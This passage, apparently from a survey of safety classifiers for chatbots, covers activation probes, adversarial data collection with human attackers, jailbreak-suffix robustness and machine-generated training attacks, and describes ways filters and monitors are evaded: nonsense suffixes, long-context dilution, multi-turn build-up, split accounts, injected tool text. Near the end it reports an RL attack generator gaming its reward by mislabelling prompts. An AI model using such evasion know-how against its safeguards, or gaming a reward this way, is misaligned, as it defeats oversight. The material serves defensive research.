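They tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. This rule saves more computing on obvious attacks than Anthropic's does, but it lets the weaker classifier block users without a check by the stronger one. It also covers only prompts, not the model's replies.

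### Reading the guarded model's activations

In Google's system and in the final version of Anthropic's, the cheap classifier is a probe, a small classifier that takes its input from inside the guarded model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The model needs them to choose its next word, and the system normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates

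$$p_t=\sigma\bigl(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The terms are as follows:

- ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, which Anthropic joins together from all layers. The model has processed all the earlier tokens by this point, so these numbers also reflect the conversation so far.
- W contains one learned weight per activation. The product W⊤ψ_t multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
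- b is a learned constant that raises or lowers the total.
- σ converts the total into p_t, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

If the filter reads only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −4, the total is (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 4 = −1.5, and its sigmoid gives p_t ≈ 0.18. Training adjusts W and b but does not change the guarded model.

A real probe has many thousands of weights but still takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

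They made two changes to the basic method. One odd token can produce a high score, so during training they average the totals over 16 consecutive tokens before applying σ. The other change deals with labels that cover whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry homework, and only one goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the loss at each token by a weight

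$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/T}}$$

where z̄_t is the averaged total at token t, the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and T controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the homework as harmless without a penalty. In a conversation that stays harmless, the highest scores get the most weight, so training concentrates on the likeliest false alarms.

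They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the decision then depends on

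$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where each z is a score before conversion to a probability. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%, far less than its first filters needed. The test of combinations was slightly generous, since the researchers chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### How much the activations add

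If the guarded model has decoded a disguised request, its activations should contain some trace of this that a probe can find. Anthropic argues that a probe is therefore harder to fool than a filter that reads only text.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, give a reason to be careful with this argument. They trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a document, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original internal computations. Others used the same model's computations as it processed a reworded or reformatted transcript. Monitors using the original computations did better on average in every setting, but they beat the best substitute by at most 0.014 AUC. A second reading of roughly the same text therefore recovered most of the useful information.

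This doesn't remove a probe's advantage over a weaker text filter, because the second reader in these experiments was the same model and could interpret requests equally well. A probe gives the filter's owner the same ability without running the model again. The experiments included no enciphered requests, so they don't show how well a probe works on heavily disguised ones.

Newer probes also have their own memory. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that updates a running summary at every token of a long session in which an AI agent uses software tools. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 83.3% for a probe without this memory and 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3, which read the text. The researchers set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

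The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on about a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. On single requests outside a session, the text-reading models did better than the probes at low false positive rates. In 28% of harmful sessions, the new probe raised its first alert only after the first harmful passage, when an agent may already have acted. In a replay of jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, at least one still got past the new probe for 16 of 88 forbidden behaviours.

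Attackers fooled hate speech classifiers by adding pleasant words, and long texts can hide attacks from safety filters in the same way. When Kramár and colleagues placed attacks inside very long prompts full of ordinary code, a probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of them. Their preferred probe, which takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%. But it missed 26% of attacks that built up gradually over several messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 14%. Both classifiers had all the necessary messages, so these failures came from how they used the context.

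A probe also needs maintenance that a text filter avoids. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one particular version of the model represents information. After a model update, the probe's owner has to check whether the probe's old weights still work.

### What remains out of reach

A hate speech classifier usually has to judge a comment before anyone has replied to it, and a website can't inspect its readers' minds. A chatbot's filter can check the model's reply as well as the user's request, so if it misses a harmful request, it can still catch the harmful reply before the user has received all of it. The chatbot's owner can also record the model's internal state.

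Neither advantage shows the filter what the user will do next. In cybersecurity, Alfano and colleagues treat writing a patch as always harmless and stealing passwords as always harmful, but scanning a network as harmful only when done for a harmful purpose. A company's own security tester and an attacker can have identical conversations with a model. The error bound then applies to whole conversations. If a share q of the people who have the same conversation mean harm and the rest do not, a classifier that reads only the conversation must misjudge some of them.

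Fifty accounts can each send the same person a mild taunt without any single message or thread looking like abuse. A website's comment moderation system has to compare accounts to detect the campaign. A chatbot provider has to do the same to detect someone who splits a dangerous question between several accounts.

AI companies therefore monitor accounts as well as exchanges. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* reports that before the company released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, and added a way to turn the tool off for accounts showing signs of misuse. Account monitoring does not show when a customer comes back under another name, or what someone does with an answer after closing the chat.

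## Rounds of attack and retraining with human attackers

Many attacks get past a filter because its training data included nothing similar, even though the text contains everything needed to recognise them. The filter's owner can pay people to attack it, then retrain it on the attacks that worked. Repeating this process is called a data flywheel.

One turn of the flywheel goes like this:

1. Developers train a classifier on the labelled text they already have.
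2. People try to fool it and see its verdict after each attempt. Suppose someone types "You have the charm of a parking ticket" and the classifier gives it 0.1, far below the threshold.
3. Other people check the label, because when an attacker and a classifier disagree, the attacker may be the one who is wrong.
4. Developers add the message to the training data as an insult and train the classifier again.

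The attackers then try to fool the new classifier. The parking ticket insult no longer works and, if the classifier has learned something general, neither does "You have the warmth of a tax form". In the formula for adversarial training, the attacker searches for the worst case. Human attackers take that role, but they usually stop at the first message that works.

### Three rounds against crowd workers

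Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds of this cycle on single messages before moving on to conversations. They trained their first classifier on Wikipedia comments. Crowd workers then tried to get past the classifier with messages they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, and each round produced 1,000 attacks. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

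From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. Having to get past both explains very little of the drop in successful attacks, because less than 1% of the messages got past the newest classifier but were caught by the original one.

The researchers also tested whether training on attacks improved the classifier more than training on other new examples. They asked workers to write 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier, and trained a second classifier on those for comparison. The table shows F1 on offensive messages (0 to 100) after three rounds.

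| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained on ordinary messages | Retrained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Attacks, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's zeros are by design, because a message counted as an attack only if that classifier let it through. The fair comparison is between the two retrained classifiers, which learned from the same number of new messages. On the attack tests, the classifier retrained on attacks scored 67.6 and the one retrained on ordinary messages scored 41.8.

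The ordinary messages were mostly of kinds the classifier could already recognize. About 18% of them contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the attacks. Attackers instead used negation, figurative language such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and insults that require knowledge of the world to understand.

The 67.6 still somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the test attacks came from the same three rounds as the training attacks, and nobody attacked the final classifier with single messages. The fourth round used conversations instead, so the score of 1.6 was measured on the previous classifier.

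In a stricter test, a classifier trained only on the first round's attacks scored an F1 of 32.1 on the third round's. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary messages scored 12.3, and one trained on three times as many scored 13.7. Some of what the first classifier learned from old attacks carried over to new ones, but it still missed most of the new attacks or raised many false alarms.

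Retraining on attacks also lowered the score on Wikipedia comments by about five points, mainly because precision fell. This is probably because the new data contained no harmless texts that resemble attacks. Workers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless messages, which made up nine tenths of the new data, were friendly small talk.

### Attacks in both directions

In the next large project, *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) recruited and trained 20 annotators and had them write both hateful texts that the classifier would pass and acceptable texts that it would flag. Over four rounds, the annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The first classifier they attacked had been trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets.

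In the first round, annotators used their own ideas. In the second, the researchers gave them a list of weak points known from earlier studies. In the third and fourth, annotators took inspiration from real hateful content online, and in the fourth, each annotator focused on one target group.

From the second round on, half of the entries came from contrast sets, which are pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. An annotator took an existing entry and changed as little as possible to flip its label. For example, they changed the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council, or turned a claim that a group is a threat into a denial. A classifier that reacts only to the name of a group will misclassify one text in some of these pairs.

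Vidgen and colleagues tracked the model error rate, the share of attackers' entries that the current classifier gets wrong. It fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

These figures are hard to compare across rounds. Vidgen and colleagues argue that they understate the progress, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder entries. But the figures may also overstate it, because half of the later entries were contrast sets, which annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's verdicts and so could not adjust until they fooled it.

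Fixed test sets avoid both problems. The researchers set aside a tenth of each round's entries and tested every classifier on them, using macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for acceptable ones. On the entries from the fourth round, which none of these classifiers had trained on, the results were:

| Training data | Macro F1 on round 4 |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | 60.9 |
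| Public datasets and round 1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 alone | 52.4 |
| Round 2 alone | 74.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the second round. Training on its roughly 8,000 entries alone worked as well as training on them together with the first round and nearly half a million public entries. The first round was slightly larger but added no measurable improvement here. So the kind of attack mattered much more than the amount of data or the number of rounds.

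The second round introduced both the list of weak points and the contrast sets, and the study does not separate their effects. Half of the fourth round's test entries came from contrast sets, which favours a classifier that has trained on such entries.

The annotators' habits also affected the results. The second round's classifier scored well when the same people wrote the training and test entries, but its performance dropped substantially on entries by people whose work it had not trained on. Some annotators had also reused one sentence with a different group's name each time, which made the entries easy to learn, so the researchers banned such templates. After that, about half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. A company that tests its filter only against its regular attackers could overestimate how well the filter handles new ones.

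#### HateCheck

A test written by other people gives a more independent measure. HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Its developers chose the groups after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work for non-governmental organisations. Eighteen groups contain different forms of hate, such as threats or slurs. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

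Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers improved on HateCheck from 60% accuracy at the start to 95% for the classifier that annotators faced in the fourth round. That classifier scored 95% on hateful texts and 93% on harmless ones. Perspective had scored 77% overall in an earlier test.

The researchers point out that HateCheck is not fully independent of their data. They drew their list of weak points from the same kind of literature that HateCheck's developers had used, so annotators were partly targeting the weaknesses that HateCheck would later test. They found only 21 entries in their data (0.05%) that matched HateCheck texts apart from capitals and punctuation, but two texts can test the same weakness in different words. HateCheck can also only reveal particular weaknesses, so a score of 95% does not mean that the classifier would catch 95% of hate speech on a website.

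### Helping people find attacks

Human attackers run out of ideas, and paying them to attack a classifier is expensive. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) therefore gave their annotators a different kind of help in each round. The result was GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples, 42% of them hate speech. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round.

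In the first round, the annotators had no help, and 41.3% of their entries fooled the classifier. For the second round, the researchers machine-translated the English entries from Vidgen and colleagues and kept those that the German classifier got wrong. Annotators then only had to check that each translation made sense and had the right label, which is faster than inventing an attack.

The third round ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, and it flagged 8,056 as hate speech. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so any flagged sentence was probably a mistake. Annotators checked 3,227 of them, starting with those flagged with the highest confidence, and found that only 48 were hate speech. The rest provided examples of harmless text that the classifier misjudged, without anyone having to write them.

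In the fourth round, annotators wrote contrast sets based on examples that the classifier had misclassified or labelled with low confidence. The classifier got 37.8% of these entries wrong, compared with 31.3% of the entries that annotators wrote freely with live feedback in the same round. Contrast sets can therefore be hard for a classifier even when their writers can't see its predictions, though these were based on hard examples.

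Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points, both on GAHD's test set and on a German version of HateCheck. The rounds differed in size, so the researchers also compared them using 800 examples from each. The table shows how much each addition changed accuracy on the German HateCheck, from a baseline of 76.8%.

| Added training data | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 800 free attacks | +2.8 |
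| 800 translated attacks | +1.2 |
| 800 newspaper sentences | −2.1 |
| 800 from the contrast-set round | +1.3 |
| 800 from all four rounds mixed | +9.8 |
| All 7,701 training examples | +12.2 |

The mixture did far better than any single source, and 800 mixed examples gave four fifths of the full set's improvement. This is partly because the mixture is more balanced. Newspaper sentences are nearly all harmless, so training on them alone makes a classifier too lenient, while the translated attacks are three-quarters hateful and make it too strict. But balance doesn't explain the whole difference, because the free attacks were fairly balanced, at 46% hateful, and gave less than a third of the mixture's improvement. Goldzycher and colleagues conclude that variety in how people find attacks makes the data more useful, and their results support this, at least for one language and one classifier.

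### The adversary or the extra data

Dinan and colleagues' comparison suggests that training on attacks helps more than training on ordinary examples when the test consists of attacks, but less when it consists of ordinary offensive messages. On the ordinary messages, the classifier trained on ordinary data scored 88.0 and the one trained on attacks scored 83.7. Two larger studies of this trade-off in other language tasks came to different conclusions.

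*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages, and a model had to find the answers in the text. Some workers earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled the model, and others simply wrote questions. The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

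On attack questions from an earlier project, one model's accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points higher when it had trained on successful attacks instead of ordinary questions. But on 12 other collections of questions, training on ordinary questions usually gave better results. For another model, the advantage of ordinary questions was statistically significant on nine of the 12 collections and greater than 10 points on six.

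The workers' incentives explain some of this. Models already answered questions about dates well, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided asking them. In one set of 1,130 successful attacks, only 50 questions began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. A model trained only on successful attacks gets little practice at what the earlier model did well. Adding the original training data to the attacks narrowed the gap on several datasets.

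Kaushik and colleagues also found that successful attacks alone generally made worse training data than a random selection from everything the attackers had written, including the failures. So a filter's owner should probably keep the attempts that the filter caught. They take no extra work to collect, and they give the next classifier examples that the previous one got right.

But the experiment covered only one round of attacks. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that the benefits come in later rounds, so they ran 20. Their task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether a statement follows from a given text. One example is whether a passage about Michael Faraday's family implies that he had at least nine uncles and aunts.

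To make 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten passages and collected 550 statements per round. One group of workers wrote statements without trying to fool a model, a second attacked a model that never changed, and a third attacked a model that was retrained after every round. Experts wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same passages, also without trying to fool a model.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By the end, the best training data came from people attacking the retrained model. A model trained on their attacks reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data, while humans scored 93.2%. Each attack cost about twice as much as an ordinary example, but a small number of attacks was still better value than a large number of ordinary examples, because adding more ordinary examples soon stopped helping.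 The attacks were also more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without reading the passage.

The workers who attacked the unchanging model fooled it about equally often throughout, while those who faced the retrained model succeeded less and less. If workers had simply lost interest over time, both rates should have fallen, so lost interest probably doesn't explain the falling scores in the hate speech studies.

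These results contradict those of Kaushik and colleagues less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues found an advantage on new statements about the same ten passages, each of which had roughly 700 training examples. On standard test sets with other texts, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the starting model. Neither study found that attacks generally help with unfamiliar material. The studies differ mainly in how long the attackers worked and how close the test was to the training data.

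That is more encouraging for filters with a narrow subject than for hate speech classifiers. A filter that only has to recognise requests about chemical weapons resembles the ten-passage experiment, because attackers keep returning to a small subject and many rounds could cover much of it. Hate speech has a great many targets and topics, and news events keep adding new ones. Any website that trains its filter on attacks would also benefit from including plenty of ordinary comments.

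### Attacking the chatbot instead of the classifier

In the hate speech studies, people attacked the classifier directly, but a chatbot does harm through what it writes, so its attackers aim for a bad reply. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues, including Dinan, had crowd workers hold 14-message conversations with chatbots and try to provoke offensive replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations.

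The researchers trained a classifier on these conversations and the older data, then used it to check users' messages and a chatbot's replies. If it flagged either, the system changed the subject. The table shows the share of acceptable replies in 180 attack conversations that they had kept out of training.

| Filter around the chatbot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% |
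| Newer classifier, same older data | 87.2% |
| Newer classifier with the new attacks | 94.4% |

More than half of the improvement over the 2019 classifier came from a better network, and training on the new attacks added about seven points. On the attack conversations, the classifier reached an F1 of 80.8, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without them. Crowd workers read pairs of conversations, one with the filtered chatbot and one with the unfiltered chatbot, and found the two about equally engaging.

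The test conversations came from the same project as the training data, so the 94.4% probably overstates how well the filter would do against attackers with other habits. A version that saw only single messages still reached 78.3, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the attacks and only a little from the context. That differs from the experiment with friendly chats, where workers deliberately wrote lines whose meaning depended on context. A chatbot's offensive reply is more often offensive by itself.

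Xu and colleagues also studied what makes people good at getting offensive replies from a chatbot. Most workers began by swearing at it, which older classifiers already caught. When new instructions suggested open questions on sensitive topics, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and got more offensive replies. They also did better later in a conversation and after they had completed more conversations, and those who succeeded early were more likely to come back. An owner who hires strangers for one quick test will therefore underestimate what a practised attacker can do.

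Google gave crowd workers a similar task for an early chatbot model. It told them to try to provoke an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation with five to ten exchanges, and to mark any unsafe reply with a thumbs-down, according to the instructions printed in *LaMDA* (2022).

### When a single failure is too many

A website can tolerate a few insults that get past its filter, but for some requests to a language model, one success may be enough to do serious damage. In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how close adversarial training could bring a filter to never failing. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes the test, which used a harmless task in place of a dangerous one. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character came to harm.

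The researchers trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts and then ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote excerpts describing injuries that the classifier scored below 0.05. In the second, a language model paraphrased those attacks. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The researchers trained every version of the classifier on the same number of excerpts, replacing ordinary ones with attacks, so extra data can't explain the results.

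| Average time to find one attack | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining doubled the time attackers needed to beat the classifier. The tool cut that time by more than a third, so contractors with the tool beat the final classifier almost as fast as contractors without it had beaten the first. The times without the tool come from a smaller experiment and are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for beating the final classifier without the tool is 31 to 67 minutes.

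The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a small sample, the worst text that got past the first classifier described a character losing his only hand, while the worst that got past the final one only implied that someone's father had died. However, the measured robustness depended on who was attacking. When the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, because they searched in different ways.

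Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that retraining had not introduced many new weaknesses while fixing old ones, which is reassuring. But it also means that some of the original weaknesses remained after three rounds.

None of this was visible on ordinary stories, where the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a large random test. Ziegler and colleagues achieved these low miss rates by setting the threshold at about 0.002, which blocked around a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage to the stories because the language model could try another sentence, but a chatbot user has no such remedy when the filter blocks a harmless question.

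Repeated rounds of attack and retraining raised the time an attacker needed to find a failure from 20 minutes to 44. This is sobering for high-stakes uses, because an attacker who needs only one success can easily spend that long. Ziegler and colleagues used a small classifier with 304 million parameters. They thought a larger one would fail less often but expected the basic problem to remain.

### Training on attacks against another system

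Developers sometimes train a filter on attacks that were aimed at other systems. Inan and colleagues at Meta built Llama Guard's training set from prompts that people had written to test Anthropic's models. They kept only the first message of each conversation and had one of Meta's language models write new replies, some of which complied and some of which refused. Meta's red team, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures, then labelled the prompts and replies. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of which were used for training.

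This approach takes little work and gave good results on the tests of the time, but it covers only half of the cycle of attack and retraining. The people who wrote the prompts were trying to get harmful replies from a chatbot and had never seen Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues describe no round in which anyone attacked Llama Guard itself and the team retrained it on the successful attacks. Keeping only the first message also removed whatever attackers had built up over several turns. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about planning crimes but only 166 about weapons and 89 about self-harm.

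Later filters covered a wider range of attacks. *AgentRedBench* (2026) credits WildGuard, a 2024 filter, with better coverage of jailbreaks, but notes that Llama Guard, WildGuard and two other successors were all trained on chat-style data. An AI agent that handles someone's email also reads text from its tools, where an attacker can hide instructions. People who type attacks into a chat window don't produce examples of this.

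### Learning from live attacks

A filter in daily use meets far more attackers than any company could hire, so its own traffic is an obvious source of attacks for the next round. But it is hard to tell which of these attacks worked. Real attackers don't report their successes as hired ones do, so a successful attack appears in the log only as an exchange that the filter classified as harmless. The attacks that are easy to collect from logs are the ones the filter already blocks. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that these are still worth keeping, but they don't reveal the filter's gaps.

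To find attacks the filter missed, its owner needs another signal. A second classifier with different weaknesses can reread a sample of the traffic, and investigators can check accounts that look suspicious for other reasons. The owner can also pay people to report what worked, as Anthropic did with its prize money. If the owner knows who wrote each attack, it can keep some people's attacks out of training and use them for testing. Anthropic did this when it tested its probe in 2026, much as Vidgen and colleagues had done with their annotators. With anonymous traffic, one attacker may use many accounts and so contribute to both the training and test sets.

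Live data also needs more checking than the work of hired attackers. Xu and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day because of its racist and sexist tweets. A filter could fail in a similar way if its owner treated users' complaints about wrongful blocks as correct labels. Attackers could simply complain about each blocked attack, and the next version would learn to let it through.

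## Adversarial training data written by machines

Human attackers are slow and expensive, and attacks from live traffic come without reliable labels. A program can produce thousands of attacks in an hour. It starts from a labelled text or an instruction, so each attack also comes with a label, though not always a correct one. Researchers use the phrase "synthetic adversarial data" for three different things:

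- **Automatic edits** change existing texts, for example by misspelling words or adding noise, and keep the original labels.
- **Steered generation** has a language model write new texts that a particular classifier gets wrong.
- **Rule-based generation** has a language model write new texts from a written policy about what is allowed, without reference to any classifier's mistakes.

Only steered generation searches for the worst case, as the formula for adversarial training requires. Automatic edits and rule-based generation produce many typical cases. This is easier and has often worked better in the experiments so far.

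### Automatic edits

Perturbation augmentation means adding edited copies of texts to the training data. Gröndahl and colleagues did this when they retrained hate speech classifiers on misspelled comments, and Lees and colleagues did it with random letter swaps. It helps only if the original label still fits the edited text and the edit resembles what attackers do.

Safety filters have to handle a kind of edit that was rare in attacks on hate speech classifiers. In 2023, researchers showed that a program could search for a suffix of odd words and symbols that made language models comply when it was added to a harmful request. The search takes a minute or more per suffix, which is slow for producing training data. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, tried two faster substitutes. One adds twenty random strings to the end of a text,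 which takes less than a tenth of a second. The other takes a single step of the search, replaces every word of the suffix at once, and keeps the seven most promising results. This takes about two seconds per suffix.

They used these suffixes to train Adversarial Prompt Shield, a small filter with 66 million parameters. Its other training data included the attacks that Dinan et al. and Xu et al. had collected from crowd workers. The table shows average F1 on unsafe texts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

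| Classifier | Original texts | With random suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' classifier | 70.5 | 47.2 |
| New filter, no noise in training | 73.9 | 60.4 |
| New filter, random suffixes | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| New filter, one-step suffixes | 73.4 | 73.2 |

The drop was larger than average on the crowd workers' attacks from 2019. Xu and colleagues' classifier had trained on attacks of this kind and scored 83.9 on them, but adding a few random strings to the end lowered the score to 8.8, undoing the benefit of that training.

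Training on suffixes that take little compute to produce also helped against suffixes from the full search. Without a filter, three open models gave harmful replies to 25% to 45% of requests with such suffixes. The filter trained on random suffixes cut this to below 2%, and the one trained on one-step suffixes cut it to zero. Random strings are far from the worst case, but they may be enough here because a filter that has learned to ignore one nonsense string can probably ignore another.

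However, the comparison with older filters favored the new ones, because the requests came from AdvBench, which Adversarial Prompt Shield had trained on and the older classifier had not. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the test couldn't show whether the new filters also blocked harmless requests with odd endings. Kim and colleagues put noise only at the end of texts and suggest placing it elsewhere as a next step.

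### Steering the choice of words

Classifiers trained on comments from the web often flag text as toxic just because it mentions a minority group. In one dataset, over 93% of the texts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could score well on those texts by flagging the word "Jewish". In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to produce a more balanced dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half meant to be toxic and half meant to be harmless. About 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords, which makes the toxic ones hard to detect.

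The researchers collected 20 to 50 example sentences for each group and label, then showed GPT-3 a selection and had it write another in the same vein. They produced 95% of the dataset this way. For the remaining 14,174 statements they used a method called ALICE, which brings a classifier into the choice of each word:

$$\log p(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i}) \propto \lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

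Here w₀:ᵢ is the text so far and wᵢ₊₁ is a candidate for the next word. p_LM is the language model's probability for that word, and p_CLF is the classifier's probability for the wrong label once the word is added to the text. The weights λ_L and λ_C, both 0.5 in ToxiGen, balance fluency against fooling the classifier. At each step, the program keeps the ten best partial sentences and extends them.

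Suppose GPT-3 is writing an insult about some neighbours and has reached "They are so". It gives "vile" a probability of 0.20 as the next word, and the classifier gives the resulting text a 0.1 chance of being harmless. For "noisy", the figures are 0.10 and 0.6. If the two probabilities have equal weight, the program ranks the words by their product, so "noisy" (0.06) ranks above "vile" (0.02).

But "They are so noisy" is also a milder sentence, and the classifier may be right to pass it. This happened often in ToxiGen. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated two statements from each of 125 prompts, one with ALICE and one without, and had people rate them. The ALICE statements fooled the classifier HateBERT more often, 26.4% of the time compared with 16.8%. But their labels were less reliable, because only 40.3% of those meant to be toxic were, compared with 67.7% without ALICE.

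The researchers trained classifiers on the intended labels anyway. The table shows HateBERT's AUC on three sets of human-written texts and on ToxiGen's own test set, whose labels people had checked. The steered and unsteered training sets were the same size.

| Test set | No ToxiGen | Steered | Unsteered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
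| Vidgen and colleagues' entries | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training on machine-written statements clearly helped classifiers detect human-written hate speech, but steering the generation of those statements added little. HateBERT improved most when trained on both steered and unsteered statements, perhaps only because this doubled the amount of data. A second classifier gained less overall and did slightly better with steered statements than with unsteered ones.

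The much larger gain on ToxiGen's own test set suggests that HateBERT also learned patterns in GPT-3's writing that don't appear in human hate speech. People couldn't easily see those patterns. For 90.5% of the machine-written test statements, most annotators thought the writer was human.

### Rewarding a generator for the filter's mistakes

ALICE changes how GPT-3's words are selected but leaves GPT-3 itself alone. Reinforcement learning goes further and trains the generator to attack. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, describe a method that Apple researchers tested on a filter with 300 million parameters:

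1. Train the filter on labelled prompts and calculate its loss on each one.
2. Discard the 20% with the highest loss, since many of their labels are probably wrong. From the rest, keep those with above-average loss.
3. Fine-tune a larger language model on these hard prompts, so that it learns to write similar ones.
4. Train this generator further with reinforcement learning, using the filter's loss as the reward.
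5. Have the generator write 10,000 new prompts, safe and unsafe, and train the filter on them.

The reward for a prompt is r = −log p, where p is the probability that the filter gives to the intended label. The algorithm compares it with the other prompts in the same batch:

$$R_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A prompt with a positive R was harder than average, and training makes the generator more likely to write prompts like it. A penalty keeps the generator from drifting too far from its earlier version.

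The table shows results on ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot conversations.

| Data from the generator | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| After fine-tuning on hard prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After two rounds | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning raised AUPRC, so the filter got better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. F1 fell, probably because the scores shifted and the old threshold no longer fit. Reinforcement learning did not help in the first round and did clear damage in the second.

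When the researchers read the generated prompts, they found out why. The generator had started writing unsafe prompts when it was supposed to write safe ones, and vice versa. Mislabelled prompts can earn a higher reward. If a prompt is hard but correctly labelled, the filter might give the right label a probability of 0.5, for a reward of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the generator writes an obviously unsafe prompt under the label "safe", the filter might give that label a probability of only 0.1, for a reward of 2.30. The filter is right to reject that label, but the next round of training teaches it the wrong answer.

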